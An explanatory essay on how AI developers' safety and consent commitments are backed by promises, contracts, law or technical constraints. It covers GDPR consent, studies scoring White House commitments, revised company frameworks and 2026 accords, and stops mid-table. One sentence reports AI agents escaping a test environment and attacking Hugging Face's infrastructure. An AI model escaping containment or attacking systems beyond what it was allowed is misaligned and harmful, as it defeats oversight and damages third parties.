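# Technical Constraints and Voluntary Compliance in AI Safety and Consent

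## Promises, contracts, laws and built-in limits

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) publish statements about what their systems will not do and whose permission they will respect. A safety commitment rules out a harmful use, such as helping to build a weapon. A consent commitment allows a use only with someone's permission, such as imitating a person's voice only if that person agrees. Some of these commitments rely on voluntary compliance, meaning that the company chooses to keep its word, as with those that leading developers made at the White House in 2023. Others are backed by contracts or statutes, or by a technical constraint, which is a feature of the system that prevents or limits an act regardless of what anyone chooses.

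The wording of a restriction rarely shows whether it is a promise, a contract term, a law or a built-in limit. Take the sentence "our model will not be used for emotion recognition at work", where emotion recognition means software that infers an employee's mood from a face or voice. A developer can post the sentence on its website as a promise, or write it into its usage policy, the terms on what customers may do with the model. *The European Union's AI Act* (Smuha, 2025) lists emotion recognition in workplaces among the practices that Article 5 of this EU law already prohibits. The developer can also run a classifier, a second model that scores inputs or outputs for a prohibited category, and block the requests it flags.

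The sentence also leaves out who might do the forbidden thing. The promise binds the developer, the usage policy binds the customer, and the statute binds everyone within its scope. The classifier affects only the requests that pass through it.

### One speed limit, four arrangements

The same problem arises in driving. A person might keep to 65 miles per hour because of a promise, a rental contract, the law or a device that limits the car's speed. The promise and the rental contract below are invented, but Virginia began requiring the device for some dangerous drivers in 2026.

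| What stands behind "this car will not exceed 65" | Who can break it | When a breach is stopped or punished | Who can change it | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise: the driver gives a friend their word | The driver, at any moment | Afterwards, if at all, through lost trust | The driver | The words, and whatever the driving happens to reveal |
| Contract: a rental company's terms cap the speed | The customer, at the risk of a claim | Afterwards, if the company finds out and acts | Both parties; with standard terms, mostly the company that drafts them | The terms, if the company publishes them; seldom the breaches |
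| Law: the state posts a limit | Any driver, at the risk of a penalty | Afterwards, if the police catch the driver | The legislature or road authority | The statute, the signs and the court records |
| Mechanism: a governor holds the car's speed down | Someone who can tamper with the device or exploit a fault | Before the car passes the limit | Whoever controls the device and its map | Very little, unless someone must certify, log or disclose |

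An AI developer has a different role in each row. It can change its own promise by editing a web page. It enforces its own usage policy, and may overlook a breach to keep a large customer. The employee whose face the software reads is not a party to the contract that contains that policy and usually cannot sue under it. The developer also sets the threshold at which a classifier blocks a request, and outsiders see only the refusals.

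Actual devices don't fit the table's last row exactly. *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'* (Hurd, 2026) describes Virginia's speed limiter, which connects to the car's onboard computer and stops the driver from accelerating past the posted limit. About 100 drivers have received one after a reckless driving conviction. For merging and emergencies, the driver can exceed the limit by 5 miles per hour for 30 seconds, twice per key cycle. The device cannot apply the brakes, so a car already above the limit can stay above it for a while. Some users report that faulty positioning places them on the wrong road, which could hold a car on a 65-mile-per-hour highway to the 35-mile-per-hour limit of a street alongside. One driver has already got into trouble for tampering with the device.

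The European Commission's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe* describes a requirement for all new cars sold from July 2024. Manufacturers may choose among four designs. Two only warn the driver, by sound or vibration. A third pushes back against the driver's foot, and the fourth gently slows the car, but the driver can override either by pressing the pedal harder. The driver therefore still chooses the speed under all four designs. A built-in feature counts as a technical constraint only if the person it is meant to restrain cannot simply dismiss it. If an AI product shows a warning and then carries out the request, the warning is not a technical constraint.

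Virginia's scheme also combines law and mechanism. The Code of Virginia's *Establishment of Intelligent Speed Assistance Program; penalty* makes the device a condition of a restricted driving licence and makes tampering a Class 1 misdemeanour, so a driver who defeats the device can still be prosecuted. A state commission certifies each model. The device must record every attempt to bypass it, and the log must be able to reach the commission within 24 hours of collection. These duties fill the emptiest cell in the table. A device that a manufacturer fitted voluntarily might restrain the driver equally well, but nobody outside the company would know whether it was switched on.

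According to Hurd, supporters of the programme point out that many people drive on a suspended licence, so a legal ban alone does not keep them off the road. Offenders who can choose between the governor and a licence that covers only commuting tend to pick the governor. A mechanism that reliably blocks one act can leave a person freer to do everything else.

### Two meanings of "enforceable"

A rule can be enforceable in two senses. A lawyer usually means that a court or regulator can act on a breach, while an engineer may mean that the system itself prevents the breach. A contract clause can be enforceable in court even if nothing stops a customer from violating it. If a classifier blocks an act that no contract or statute forbids, the developer can remove the classifier without giving anyone grounds to complain.

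The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made this difference central to the study of internet regulation. In *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig (1999) argued that four kinds of constraint regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture. He used "architecture" to mean the physical world as people find it, including walls, locks and highways. Online, the architecture is software and hardware, which determine whether a visitor needs a password, whether a transaction leaves a trace and whether two people can encrypt their messages. Law, and largely norms too, work by threatening punishment after the act, whereas architecture constrains people as they act: "one doesn't walk through a brick wall only to be punished later on".

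Lessig's list partly overlaps with the table. Bare promises depend mostly on norms, and contracts depend on law. His market constraint, the price of doing something, has no row in the table, though companies keep promises partly because they fear losing customers.

He also showed how a government can use one constraint to change another. A state that wants less smoking can ban cigarettes, tax them, pay for advertisements against them, or order manufacturers to cut the nicotine. Only the ban regulates smokers directly. The nicotine order changes the product, much as Virginia's statute changes the car. Lessig expected this indirect method to be the most effective in cyberspace, where a legislature could regulate the code or the firms that write it.

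Grimmelmann (2005), in *Regulation by Software*, accepted most of this and objected to treating software as a kind of building. Software resembles a wall in being automated, since it runs without a human decision in each case, and immediate, since it prevents conduct instead of punishing it. But programmers can make it follow rules far more intricate than anything a builder could pour in concrete. Grimmelmann drew several consequences from that combination, and they apply to AI safeguards with little change:

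- Software applies rules, and a rule can take account only of facts that the programmer chose in advance. A judge can hear about an emergency afterwards and excuse the driver.
- The people subject to the software may be unable to find out where the line runs. Even its authors may not understand why it reached a particular result.
- Nobody can ignore a software rule in the way that neighbours ignore a legal right they do not care to assert. At best they can undo the result later.
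- Software fails suddenly. A single error or a successful attack can take it from working to useless.

Prevention therefore has a drawback that punishment does not. An essay on Lessig's work in Cato Unbound, an online magazine, gives the example of speed bumps, which may enforce a 25-mile-per-hour limit but lead to deaths if they delay ambulances. Virginia's 30-second override is meant to restore some of the flexibility that a police officer would supply, but it too is a fixed rule. A developer that blocks requests to read emotions from faces has the same problem, because the software may be unable to tell an employer from a psychologist with willing volunteers.

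A separate question is who controls the mechanism. In a short magazine essay, *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, Lessig argued that people choose the values in code, since they write it and can rewrite it. If government stays out, private firms with their own interests make that choice. For Lessig, the open question was whether the public would have any part in it.

### Why principles are not enough

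Lessig worried that code could govern people without their noticing, whereas the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt worried about ethical statements that don't constrain anyone. He noted in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) that at least 84 initiatives had published principles for AI, and that these had converged on something close to the principles of medical ethics. He thought this resemblance was misleading because medicine has four supports that AI development lacks.

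Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe patients a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the patient's interests first. Company staff owe their main fiduciary duty to shareholders. Over the medical profession's long history, scandals and atrocities led to specific codes of conduct. Ethics committees and licensing are among medicine's tested methods for turning principles into daily practice. A negligent doctor can face a malpractice claim or lose the right to practise, whereas someone expelled from one of the main professional bodies in computing can go on working as before.

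Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, which found that the mere existence of a code of ethics had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. An effect appeared only where organisations built the code into their culture and actively enforced it. Most of this evidence comes from outside AI, so it supports a presumption about AI companies but does not measure their behaviour directly. His explanation is that signing a code without enforceable obligations "costs developers nothing" and can immediately improve their reputation.

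He also does not think that engineering alone can close the gap. Parties who agree that AI should be "fair" may disagree about what fairness requires, and somebody must settle this before a programmer can implement it. Each step from the principle to a detailed requirement therefore needs its own justification. On this view, a mechanism can enforce a contested reading of a principle as efficiently as an agreed one, which is close to Lessig's concern about who writes the code.

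*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) later followed up the suspicion about reputation by examining 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 contained "ethics" or a related word. In 2024, "safe" and its variants appeared 687 times and "ethics" 7 times. The paper connects this pattern with ethics-washing, the use of ethical language to benefit a company's reputation rather than to bind its conduct. Word counts are weak evidence for that, however, because a company could make and keep a strict safety commitment without ever using the word "ethics".

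The European Union responded to the weakness of voluntary codes with legislation. According to Smuha, the European Commission first convened a 52-member expert group, about half of it from industry, which published voluntary ethics guidelines in April 2019. By June the group was recommending new legal safeguards, and the EU adopted the AI Act in spring 2024. The act narrows the legal gap Mittelstadt described, though perhaps by less than it appears. Smuha argues that it leaves critical regulatory tasks largely to AI providers, without adequate oversight. She also criticises the exceptions that let police use live facial recognition in public places for certain listed purposes, with prior authorisation. Member states can install the cameras in advance and configure them for identification when an exception applies. Once the cameras are installed, the limit on their wider use is legal rather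 than technical.

### What valid consent requires

A ban on emotion recognition at work can be the same for everybody, but a commitment to respect permission needs more procedures because permission varies between people and can change from day to day. The most developed legal definition of consent is in the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016). The European Data Protection Board (2020) explains its conditions through examples in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679*.

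Consent must be freely given, which means a person can refuse or withdraw without suffering for it. A photo-editing app that will not run unless users share their location for advertising does not obtain valid consent, because editing a photo requires neither location data nor advertising. Employers can seldom rely on consent, because staff may fear the consequences of refusing. The Board does accept consent when an employer wants to film part of an office and offers equivalent desks elsewhere to anyone who objects.

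Consent must also be specific and informed. A town that collects email addresses to send news of roadworks has permission to use them only for that purpose. If the use changes considerably, the old consent lapses and the organisation must ask again. People must know what they are agreeing to, and the organisation must tell them beforehand that they can withdraw consent. People must then signal agreement unambiguously, by a statement or a clear affirmative action.

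Finally, consent must be revocable, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. In the Board's example, a festival obtains permission for marketing with one click during a ticket sale but accepts withdrawals only by telephone in office hours, which breaks the rule even though the call is free. After a withdrawal, earlier uses remain lawful, but the organisation must stop the processing concerned and delete the data unless another legal ground justifies keeping them. It may not quietly switch to a different legal ground to continue the processing.

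A sincere promise to "use your data only with your permission" is not enough. Someone has to record who agreed, for what purpose and what they had read beforehand. Every later use has to depend on that record, and a withdrawal of consent has to reach every process that relies on it. Otherwise, a person's wishes are respected only if whoever holds the data chooses to respect them. Website operators face this problem when they use a robots.txt file to ask automated crawlers to stay away, because a crawler's operator can disregard the request.

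Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to prove that a person consented. The Board suggests keeping information about the online session in which the person agreed, along with the wording shown at the time. Pointing to a correctly configured website would not be enough, because the configuration does not prove that this particular person agreed.

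## How far companies keep their voluntary commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight promises to the White House about how they would build and release their models. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Companies faced no penalty for breaking the promises, and the White House created no system for checking them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial check by scoring all 16 signatories on all eight promises.

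### Sixteen companies, eight promises

The White House text was too loosely worded to mark each promise as simply kept or broken. One promise, for instance, committed companies "generally" to protecting children and advancing privacy. The researchers therefore divided the eight promises into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, with a source and a quotation for each, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

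The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77%, Microsoft with 73%, and Amazon and Meta with 67% each. These six companies made up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes technical advice on safety practices. No other company scored above 53%. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI each scored 37%, and Apple came last with 13%.

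The scores varied just as much from promise to promise.

| Promise | Indicators | What companies' public documents showed |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming: have insiders and outsiders attack a model to find its dangers | 3 | Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented tests in every risk area on the White House's list |
| Share information about risks | 4 | All 16 had joined a forum for this; only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements giving a government institute access to their models |
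| Protect model weights | 3 | Average 17%; 11 companies scored 0% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | Average 34%; eight companies scored 0% |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 4 | Average 92%, or 84% among the eight companies that make such models |
| Report publicly on abilities, limits and risks | 7 | All 16 reported what their models can do; all but Apple named inappropriate uses |
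| Research risks to society | 4 | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | No company showed that it supported efforts to help citizens understand the technology |

The 17% for model weights matters most for the technical constraints described in later sections. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's classifiers or account checks. The White House commitments included cybersecurity around the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of these three indicators, and no company met all three. Only Anthropic disclosed an insider-risk programme, while OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments with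 access controls.

Some of the zero scores are less damning than they look. All 16 companies signed essentially the same text, but several do little model development and so have few weights to protect. The July 2023 version also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September version covered only models more powerful than the signatory's own best. A company could therefore release a weaker model without any of the promised tests and still meet its commitments.

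### What a score based on disclosure can show

A zero in the study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only the promise on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, so a signatory could have kept all its other promises in private and still scored badly. Some secrecy about security is also sensible, since a full account of how a company protects its weights would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but they point out that at least one company met each of the three security indicators. The other companies could probably have disclosed more.

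The scores can also overstate a company's compliance. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta earned the child-protection point for partnering with two child-safety organisations, although its platforms also use end-to-end encryption, which hides child sexual exploitation from anyone trying to detect it. Many companies earned full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images because they make no models that produce either.

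Bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws, show how loosely the commitments were worded. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signatures, reported an assessment by the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman. He found that OpenAI's bounty programme excluded problems with its models, and that Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's excluded jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. He thought that even these programmes arguably complied, because the promise was so vague. In the later study, OpenAI received both points for third-party reporting. Its programme may have changed by then, but a programme with large exclusions can also satisfy a yes-or-no indicator.

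Stein-Perlman found a clearer failure in testing. The White House text mentioned a model's ability to copy itself, but neither Microsoft nor Meta appeared to test for it. Meta replied that it did assess its models' autonomous cyber abilities, which could be a precursor to self-copying. Public documents can settle that dispute only if the companies choose to describe their internal testing. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, criticized companies that reported extensive red-teaming without publishing the results or saying exactly what they had tested for.

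The two scorers in the 2025 study initially disagreed on about a quarter of their 480 decisions, even though they had the same documents. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the companies' promises. A company's own lawyers would have at least as much freedom to interpret those promises.

The scores also don't measure whether the promises changed anything. Every signatory reported its models' capabilities, which any company trying to sell them would do anyway. The companies that signed first averaged 69%, well above the later ones, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the text better. The 52% figure measures how much of the promised conduct an outsider could confirm from what companies chose to publish, so the true rate of compliance could be higher or lower.

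Because of these difficulties, the researchers recommend that each commitment state its goal and what evidence would show completion, suit the signatory's business, and come with public reporting, perhaps six months after signing. They found some of this in a 2024 consent commitment, in which companies promised the White House to combat image-based sexual abuse. Meta and Microsoft accepted different duties, matched to the platforms each runs. The researchers also praised a web page where Anthropic lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken, though the page gives only Anthropic's own view of whether those actions are enough.

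### Rewriting the promise

The text of the White House commitments did not change, even after the government rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI. Companies' own frameworks have been less stable. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Several of them, such as Samsung, Mistral and Zhipu, had made no commitments to the White House. Each company agreed to write a policy explaining how it would assess severe risks and at what threshold it would act on them. This let companies with different products choose suitable limits, but it also let each company write, and later revise, the rule that others would use to judge it.

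Google published a rule of this kind long before Seoul. Its AI Principles of June 2018, which followed staff protests over work on drone footage for the Pentagon, listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the principles with a version without such a list. In the new version, it promises human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In a blog post that day, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, two senior Google executives, attributed the change to a global competition for AI leadership, in which they said democracies should lead. They argued that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security.

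The change replaced Google's 2018 ban with a standard of "appropriate" oversight. An outsider could have checked a weapons contract against the ban to see whether Google had kept it. It is much harder to establish whether a contract received appropriate oversight, and Google makes the first judgement itself.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tests for severe risks and what safeguards it requires before release. The first version appeared in December 2023 and the second on 15 April 2025. OpenAI said the revision focused more sharply on the most serious risks and set clearer requirements for reducing them. The second version dropped persuasion from the categories it tracks, leaving that risk to OpenAI's usage policies and other measures. It also added a clause that allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable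 safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the risk landscape has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

Under a clause like that, OpenAI could lower a safeguard in response to a rival and still fully comply with its framework, provided it followed the steps. The steps have some value because a public announcement gives critics something to contest, but OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions hold.

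Anthropic gave up the strongest promise of the three. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to pause training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, of February 2026, removed the unconditional commitment to pause. It also separates the steps Anthropic will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and adds published safety goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped by itself, less careful ones would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. It also said that one company could not meet some of the higher safety requirements without wider cooperation, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped.

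A unilateral pause might indeed achieve little if rivals carried on. But that argument applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and anyone who relied on it was relying on the company to pause even if its rivals did not. Competition appears in all three revisions, as a reason for the change or as a condition for future changes, and a promise that a company may withdraw under competitive pressure offers the least protection when that pressure is highest.

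Three prominent cases cannot show how often companies retreat from their commitments. The same revisions also added duties, such as Anthropic's risk reports, and without updates a framework would soon rely on obsolete tests. All three companies published and explained their changes, which is better than secretly ignoring the old text. A California statute now also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, though they may still amend them. Checking whether a company kept its commitments therefore requires comparing dated versions of its policy as well as examining its conduct, because a company can comply fully with its current policy after deleting the part that people had relied on.

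### The accords of 2026

On 29 September 2026 the White House obtained a new set of promises, the *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed in 2023, were not among the signatories. ANI's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text, under which each company must put four layers of control in place:

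1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
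4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The mention of hacking came from a recent incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Trump called the voluntary AI safety accord "morally binding". It runs to one page and states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that nobody had announced an enforcement mechanism. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters the accord was "a start". Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the mechanism for addressing the risks was still under discussion.

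The accord originally had no deadlines either, but the White House published some after the companies met the government's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then, as quoted in Reuters' *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026). LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls the deadlines binding but adds that the repercussions for missing them, if any, are unknown. The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026) describes the pledges as still voluntary and notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

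The accord is easier to check than the promises of 2023 in one respect, because a company either has or has not hired an auditor by December 31. The auditor could also examine things that public documents would not reveal, such as the controls on model weights. But a company can meet the deadline by signing a contract, and the accord does not specify what an adequate audit would involve. The auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report instead to a federal agency, which would have less reason than the company's leaders to keep the findings quiet.

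Commentators disagreed largely over whether the accord needed enforcement. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, saw it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he called it "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that existing security laws would punish negligent companies. Safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage is done.

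The *Dumfries House Principles* of 4 December 2026 contain less that anyone could check. They came from a meeting King Charles held with AI leaders in Scotland that September, and from confidential discussions that the Ditchley Foundation, a British convening body, ran afterwards. The ten principles call for AI that serves people and the environment, for prudence with the most advanced systems, and for people to remain accountable. They also ask developers to make models "safe, honest and transparent by design". The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) states that the principles are not intended to prescribe a regulatory system.

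It is not even certain that the companies signed the principles. The foundation names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among those whose staff contributed to them. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls several of these companies signatories and says it is unclear how binding the principles are. Contributing to a document is a weaker commitment than signing it, and may be no commitment at all. Mittelstadt's objection to principles applies here almost unchanged, since two companies could both endorse "honest by design" and build quite different products. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the text but told engineers that it was up to them to put it into practice, beginning with who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

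### The case for voluntary commitments

Voluntary commitments still have value, and the best argument for them begins with how quickly companies can make them. The first seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, while the EU adopted its AI Act almost five years after its expert group recommended new legal safeguards. In the United States, Congress has remained at an impasse. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September 2026 that technical progress had made the legislative ideas in an earlier House report obsolete. If the alternative is no rule at all for several years, even a promise that companies only partly keep may be worth having.

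Promises are also easier to adapt. A company can try one way of testing models and drop it if it fails, without waiting for a legislature. It can aim at safety itself, whereas a company under a statute may aim mainly at avoiding liability. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these advantages and add that voluntary measures can bring companies in different legal systems to similar practices. But the same flexibility allowed Google to delete its list.

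Reputation is supposed to enforce voluntary commitments in place of legal penalties. A company that breaks a public promise may lose customers, staff or the goodwill of regulators, but only if outsiders notice the breach and agree that it is one. Both were difficult with the 2023 commitments, because companies disclosed little and careful readers often disagreed about what counted as keeping them. Publishing comparative scores may help a little, because a company near the bottom can move up simply by disclosing more.

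Finally, voluntary commitments can serve as drafts for later law. Several people told Transformer that the 2023 promises let policymakers see prototypes of possible policies in action. The signatories agreed to follow those promises only until regulation covered the same ground. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the 2026 accord as saying that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into laws and regulations. The accord's requirements for internal controls and outside auditors already resemble provisions in state and federal drafts. This may be the soundest part of the case for voluntary commitments, because legislators can learn from the failures even if companies fall short. But the promises could also satisfy the public and remove the pressure to legislate, and no study of the AI commitments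 has measured which effect is larger.

### What happened in the chemical industry

Nobody has yet compared AI companies that signed a commitment with similar ones that did not. Such a comparison is possible in the chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the industry's reputation. A few years later the industry's main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to accept principles and codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely. The programme relied on shared advice and peer pressure and had no explicit penalties for members that fell short.

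In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether Responsible Care worked by comparing how fast its members and other chemical firms improved. They used data on chemical plants from 1987 to 1996 from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register. American law requires factories to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to it. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in the same line of business.

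King and Lenox found no evidence that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, improved their environmental performance faster than non-members. Members appeared to improve more slowly, and firms that polluted heavily for their sector were more likely to belong. King and Lenox interpreted this as opportunism, in which a firm benefits from the reputation the programme gives all its members but leaves the expensive work to others. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

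The study does not prove that joining the programme made any firm dirtier, because the researchers could not assign firms at random and members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. The programme might also have raised standards across the whole industry, which would have narrowed the gap. Still, members did no better on the best available measure, although the programme's defenders had expected norms and peer pressure to improve their performance.

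The comparison with AI is imperfect. The September 2026 accord has six corporate signatories, few enough to watch one another closely, whereas Responsible Care had to discipline a large trade association. The AI companies that signed early in 2023 also scored higher than those that followed, so there is less evidence that the worst performers joined for cover, although the scores reflect disclosure as much as conduct. But AI developers are competing to release stronger models quickly, and Anthropic and OpenAI both account for that competition in their policies. The accord has outside auditors, which Responsible Care lacked in the years King and Lenox studied. They could make a real difference, but they would need the power to publish a bad result or report it to someone who can act on it.

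King and Lenox could do their study only because a law required every large plant, member or not, to report its emissions in the same units. The companies that promised the White House they would protect their model weights did not have to publish any figures.

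## Turning a stated value into a rule a system can check

Privacy, fairness and safety have no standard units of measurement, unlike a chemical plant's emissions. Before a program can check whether an AI company has kept a promise about one of these values, someone has to decide what the value requires of a particular system and write that requirement as a condition a machine can evaluate.

### Values, norms and design requirements

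In 2013 the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed the values hierarchy, a diagram for turning values into design requirements. He describes its three levels in *Design for values* (2024). The top level contains values such as privacy, which are general descriptions of what is morally good or desirable. The middle level contains norms, which spell out what respecting a value means in a given context. The bottom level contains design requirements, which are specific enough for an engineer to implement.

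Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, fill in these levels for a system that handles personal data. They break privacy into three norms: people give informed consent to the processing of their data, the data stay confidential, and people can have them erased. Informed consent becomes a requirement for positive opt-in, so the system may not use the data until the person actively agrees. Confidentiality becomes a requirement for homomorphic encryption, which lets a system compute with data while they remain encrypted.

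Neither step down is a deduction, because a person can accept the premises and still reject the conclusion. Someone can care about privacy but deny that an opt-in button protects it, perhaps because people click such buttons without reading. Aizenberg and van den Hoven add that the same norms might be insufficient or irrelevant in another setting. An emergency department, for instance, cannot wait for an unconscious patient to opt in.

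Each item in the diagram exists "for the sake of" the one above it, a phrase that covers several relations. Encryption might be a means to confidentiality, or it might only remove one obstacle to it while staff who hold the key keep reading the files. When designers say which relation they mean, critics have something specific to dispute, and Aizenberg and van den Hoven present the diagram as a structure for this kind of debate.

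Before designers can derive rules from a value, they also have to decide what the value means. Van de Poel calls this conceptualising the value, and he uses an imagined health app to show how much the design depends on it. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little personal data as possible, store them anonymously and delete them after a time. If it means control, users must be able to decide who receives which data and change their minds later, so the app needs a database of their decisions. Privacy can also mean that information flows only where people find it fitting, such as to a doctor but not to an employer. The designers must then find out beforehand what people expect and build the app to match.

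A developer could build any of these apps and truthfully advertise that it "respects your privacy". The designs also conflict, because a database of everyone's sharing decisions is itself personal data, which a designer who understood privacy as secrecy would rather not hold.

Values also conflict with each other. Van de Poel's example is a lighter car, which uses less fuel but makes it harder to include airbags and anti-lock brakes. Designers can trade the values off on a common scale, set a minimum for each, reinterpret one of them, or look for a new design that avoids the conflict. The Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* describes one such new design, taken from one of his lectures. Dutch engineers had planned to close off the Oosterschelde estuary with a dam, which would have protected the land but destroyed the saltwater ecosystem. After fishermen and environmental groups objected,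 the engineers designed a barrier that closes only in severe weather. Van de Poel warns that when stakeholders negotiate a compromise instead, it may reflect the views of the most powerful among them.

The step from value to rule also changes the form of the judgement. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, point out that an action either complies with a norm or violates it, whereas it can serve a value to any degree. They combine the two in one formula:

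$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_{a} \; v(s,a) \quad \text{subject to } (s,a) \in AR$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is an action, and $v(s,a)$ is how well that action serves the value in that situation. $AR$, the acceptable region, contains every combination of situation and action that the norms allow. The system chooses the best action, $a^*$, from that region. If engineers express privacy only as a limit on the region, the system treats an action that barely passes the same as one that protects people well. The limit can even exclude the action that would serve privacy best.

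Someone must also decide what the system may do when no rule applies. A permissive default allows anything that no rule forbids, while a restrictive default allows only what a rule expressly permits or requires. The word "privacy" does not determine which default to use, and few published principles mention this choice. If the rules leave no acceptable action in some situation, they conflict, and a person has to decide which one to override.

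*Governance by Glass-Box* (2019) connects values to norms through a "counts-as" relation, meaning that fulfilling a norm counts as adhering to a value in a particular context. Its lowest-level requirements refer only to a system's inputs and outputs. An outsider can test them without understanding how the model works internally, but the test can use only facts that appear in those inputs and outputs.

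### From a requirement to a control

Van de Poel's hierarchy helps people argue about what a requirement should be, but it doesn't tell them whether a running system can enforce it. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes a method for deciding this for AI agents, which plan and use tools over many steps, for example to send messages or place orders. Organisations that deploy agents often follow management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute. Koch notes that an organisation can satisfy such standards while its agent still lacks meaningful controls, because the standards describe how to manage risk but contain no policy that a program could execute.

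Koch first distinguishes four things that people often confuse. A governance objective is a goal, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs. A technical control is a mechanism that serves the goal, such as a login with narrow permissions. A runtime guardrail is a control that allows, blocks, delays, escalates or changes an action while the system runs. Assurance evidence, such as a log or an audit, shows that a control exists, ran and had an effect.

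The method then has five steps. The organisation takes an objective from a standard or its own policy, rewrites it as a structured control, judges whether a running system could enforce it, assigns it to a layer of the system, and names the evidence and the person responsible. The structured control is a tuple, an ordered list with seven places:

$$\kappa = \langle a, x, r, \phi, \delta, \epsilon, o \rangle$$

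Koch's example is an agent that compares quotes and drafts purchase orders for a company. The rule that only approved vendors may receive purchase orders fills the places as follows.

| Place | Meaning | Approved-vendor rule |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | Who acts | The procurement agent |
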